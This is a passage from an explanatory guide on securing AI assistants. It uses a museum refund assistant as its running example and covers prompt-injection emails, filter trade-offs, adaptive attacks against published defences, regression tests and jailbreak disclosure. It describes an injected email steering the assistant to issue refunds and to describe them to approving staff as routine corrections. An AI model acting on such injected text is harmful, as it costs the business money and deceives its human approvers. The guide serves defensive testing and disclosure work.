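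Stricter filters miss fewer attacks but block more legitimate customers. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 sort requests about computer security into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, lower-risk work of the same kind, and benign tasks such as debugging. Anthropic also set a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the filters block some harmless ones. Red-teaming falls into the high-risk category, and in mid-2026 Anthropic expected to block such requests until it could limit access to people it trusts.

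A confirmation step only works if the screen shows staff accurate information. If the assistant writes the summary that staff approve, an injected instruction could make it describe the refund as a routine correction. The payment service should therefore supply the amount, card and booking directly from its own records. Staff who see two hundred confirmations a day will also start to click without reading, so the museum might require approval for every refund but not for every reply about opening hours.

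Combining several repairs can cover some of the gaps each one leaves. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards with its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every defence in the standard was already in use at one of the leading developers. Companies with weak safeguards could therefore improve considerably by copying their competitors. In the refund email example, the museum could remove the refund tool whenever the assistant is only answering questions, and require staff approval when the tool is available. An attack would then succeed only if the task involved refunds and staff approved the refund carelessly.

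### Why replaying the old attack is not enough

After the repair, the developers send the same email again. If it no longer works, they know only that the repair stops that email. A filter may have blocked one of its phrases, in which case an attacker who changes the phrase will still get through.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

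The original results may have been accurate for the attacks tested, which were not adapted to the defence. A defence that stops these attacks still has some value, because many attackers will copy an old prompt and give up when it fails. But a determined attacker will keep changing the attack, so the original figures were a poor estimate of what the defences could withstand. A product with several layers of defence might do better than any one of the 12, but to find out, its owner would have to let attackers adapt to the whole combination.

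The developers should therefore retest the original case along with new wordings and other routes to the same refund, such as a customer's chat message or a stored memory. Then someone who knows how the repair works, but ideally didn't build it, should spend a fixed amount of time trying to get round it. The repair's designer is likely to test the cases that the design already covers.

The retest should also include legitimate requests, since a repair can cause over-refusal. The developers can send genuine refund requests, including unusual ones such as the school group that paid in two parts, and check that staff can still approve them.

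### Tests after every change

The developers then add the original attack to a set of regression tests, which they rerun after each change, including a change of model, to catch old failures that have returned. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Rerunning the known jailbreak before release would have revealed the weakness.

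Each case also needs enough runs. If the refund email worked 10% of the time before the repair and the repair did nothing, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no refunds in ten runs. It takes 29 runs without a refund to bring that chance below 5%. The developers can instead test the new approval rule with the program that requests forbidden refunds directly. If even one refund gets through, the rule is faulty.

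MLCommons has proposed building such tests into a company's regular management cycle. Its version 0.5 jailbreak benchmark first measures how safely a system responds to ordinary test prompts, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures the drop, called the *resilience gap*. If a system gives safe answers to 95% of the ordinary prompts and 75% under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap shouldn't be reported alone, because a system that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points but is less safe than the first, both with and without the attacks.

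Since those jailbreaks are public, a small gap is weak evidence about new jailbreaks. Gray Swan avoids part of this problem by running private benchmarks on each new release. Regression tests can show, within the limits of the number of runs, that the tested version still resists the attacks in the set, but not that it resists other attacks.

The museum should also run its tests on a schedule, because a rented model or a provider's filter can change even when the museum has changed nothing. If the results shift and the museum's own records show no change, the developers know to ask the provider whether it changed something.

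### Disclosure and bounties

The museum can repair its own payment rule, but a weakness in the model itself is the provider's responsibility. Somebody has to report it to the provider, and an outsider may not know where to send the report or what will happen next. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only developers of leading models with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bug-bounty programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of answers that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

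Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave reports that companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI would benefit from better treatment of outside testers, but the complaint should be taken seriously because most researchers have fewer contacts. A shared severity scale could narrow these disputes but wouldn't end them, since the company whose model failed may still assign the scores.

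Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its scope matters to anyone planning to report. For example, Anthropic doesn't treat a technique that reveals Claude's system prompt as a cyber risk, and publishes those prompts itself. The museum's refund email would probably be a poor fit for the programme, but it might interest the provider as an example of prompt injection.

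Disclosure is harder to organise for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. A software company can often correct the faulty code and tell customers to update before the finder publishes the details. A jailbreak may exploit an ability the model needs for ordinary work, and Anthropic's draft allows for cases that will take a long time to repair. The same technique may also work on other companies' models. If the finder tells only one company, the others stay exposed, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The finder can start by giving every affected developer the restricted file, publishing only the summary, and setting a date to review what else is safe to release.

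The museum also needs a way for people to report problems. A visitor who discovers that the assistant gives out refunds should find a reporting address on the museum's website, along with a promise not to take legal action over honest reports and an expected reply time. If the museum can't afford a bounty, it could offer free tickets.
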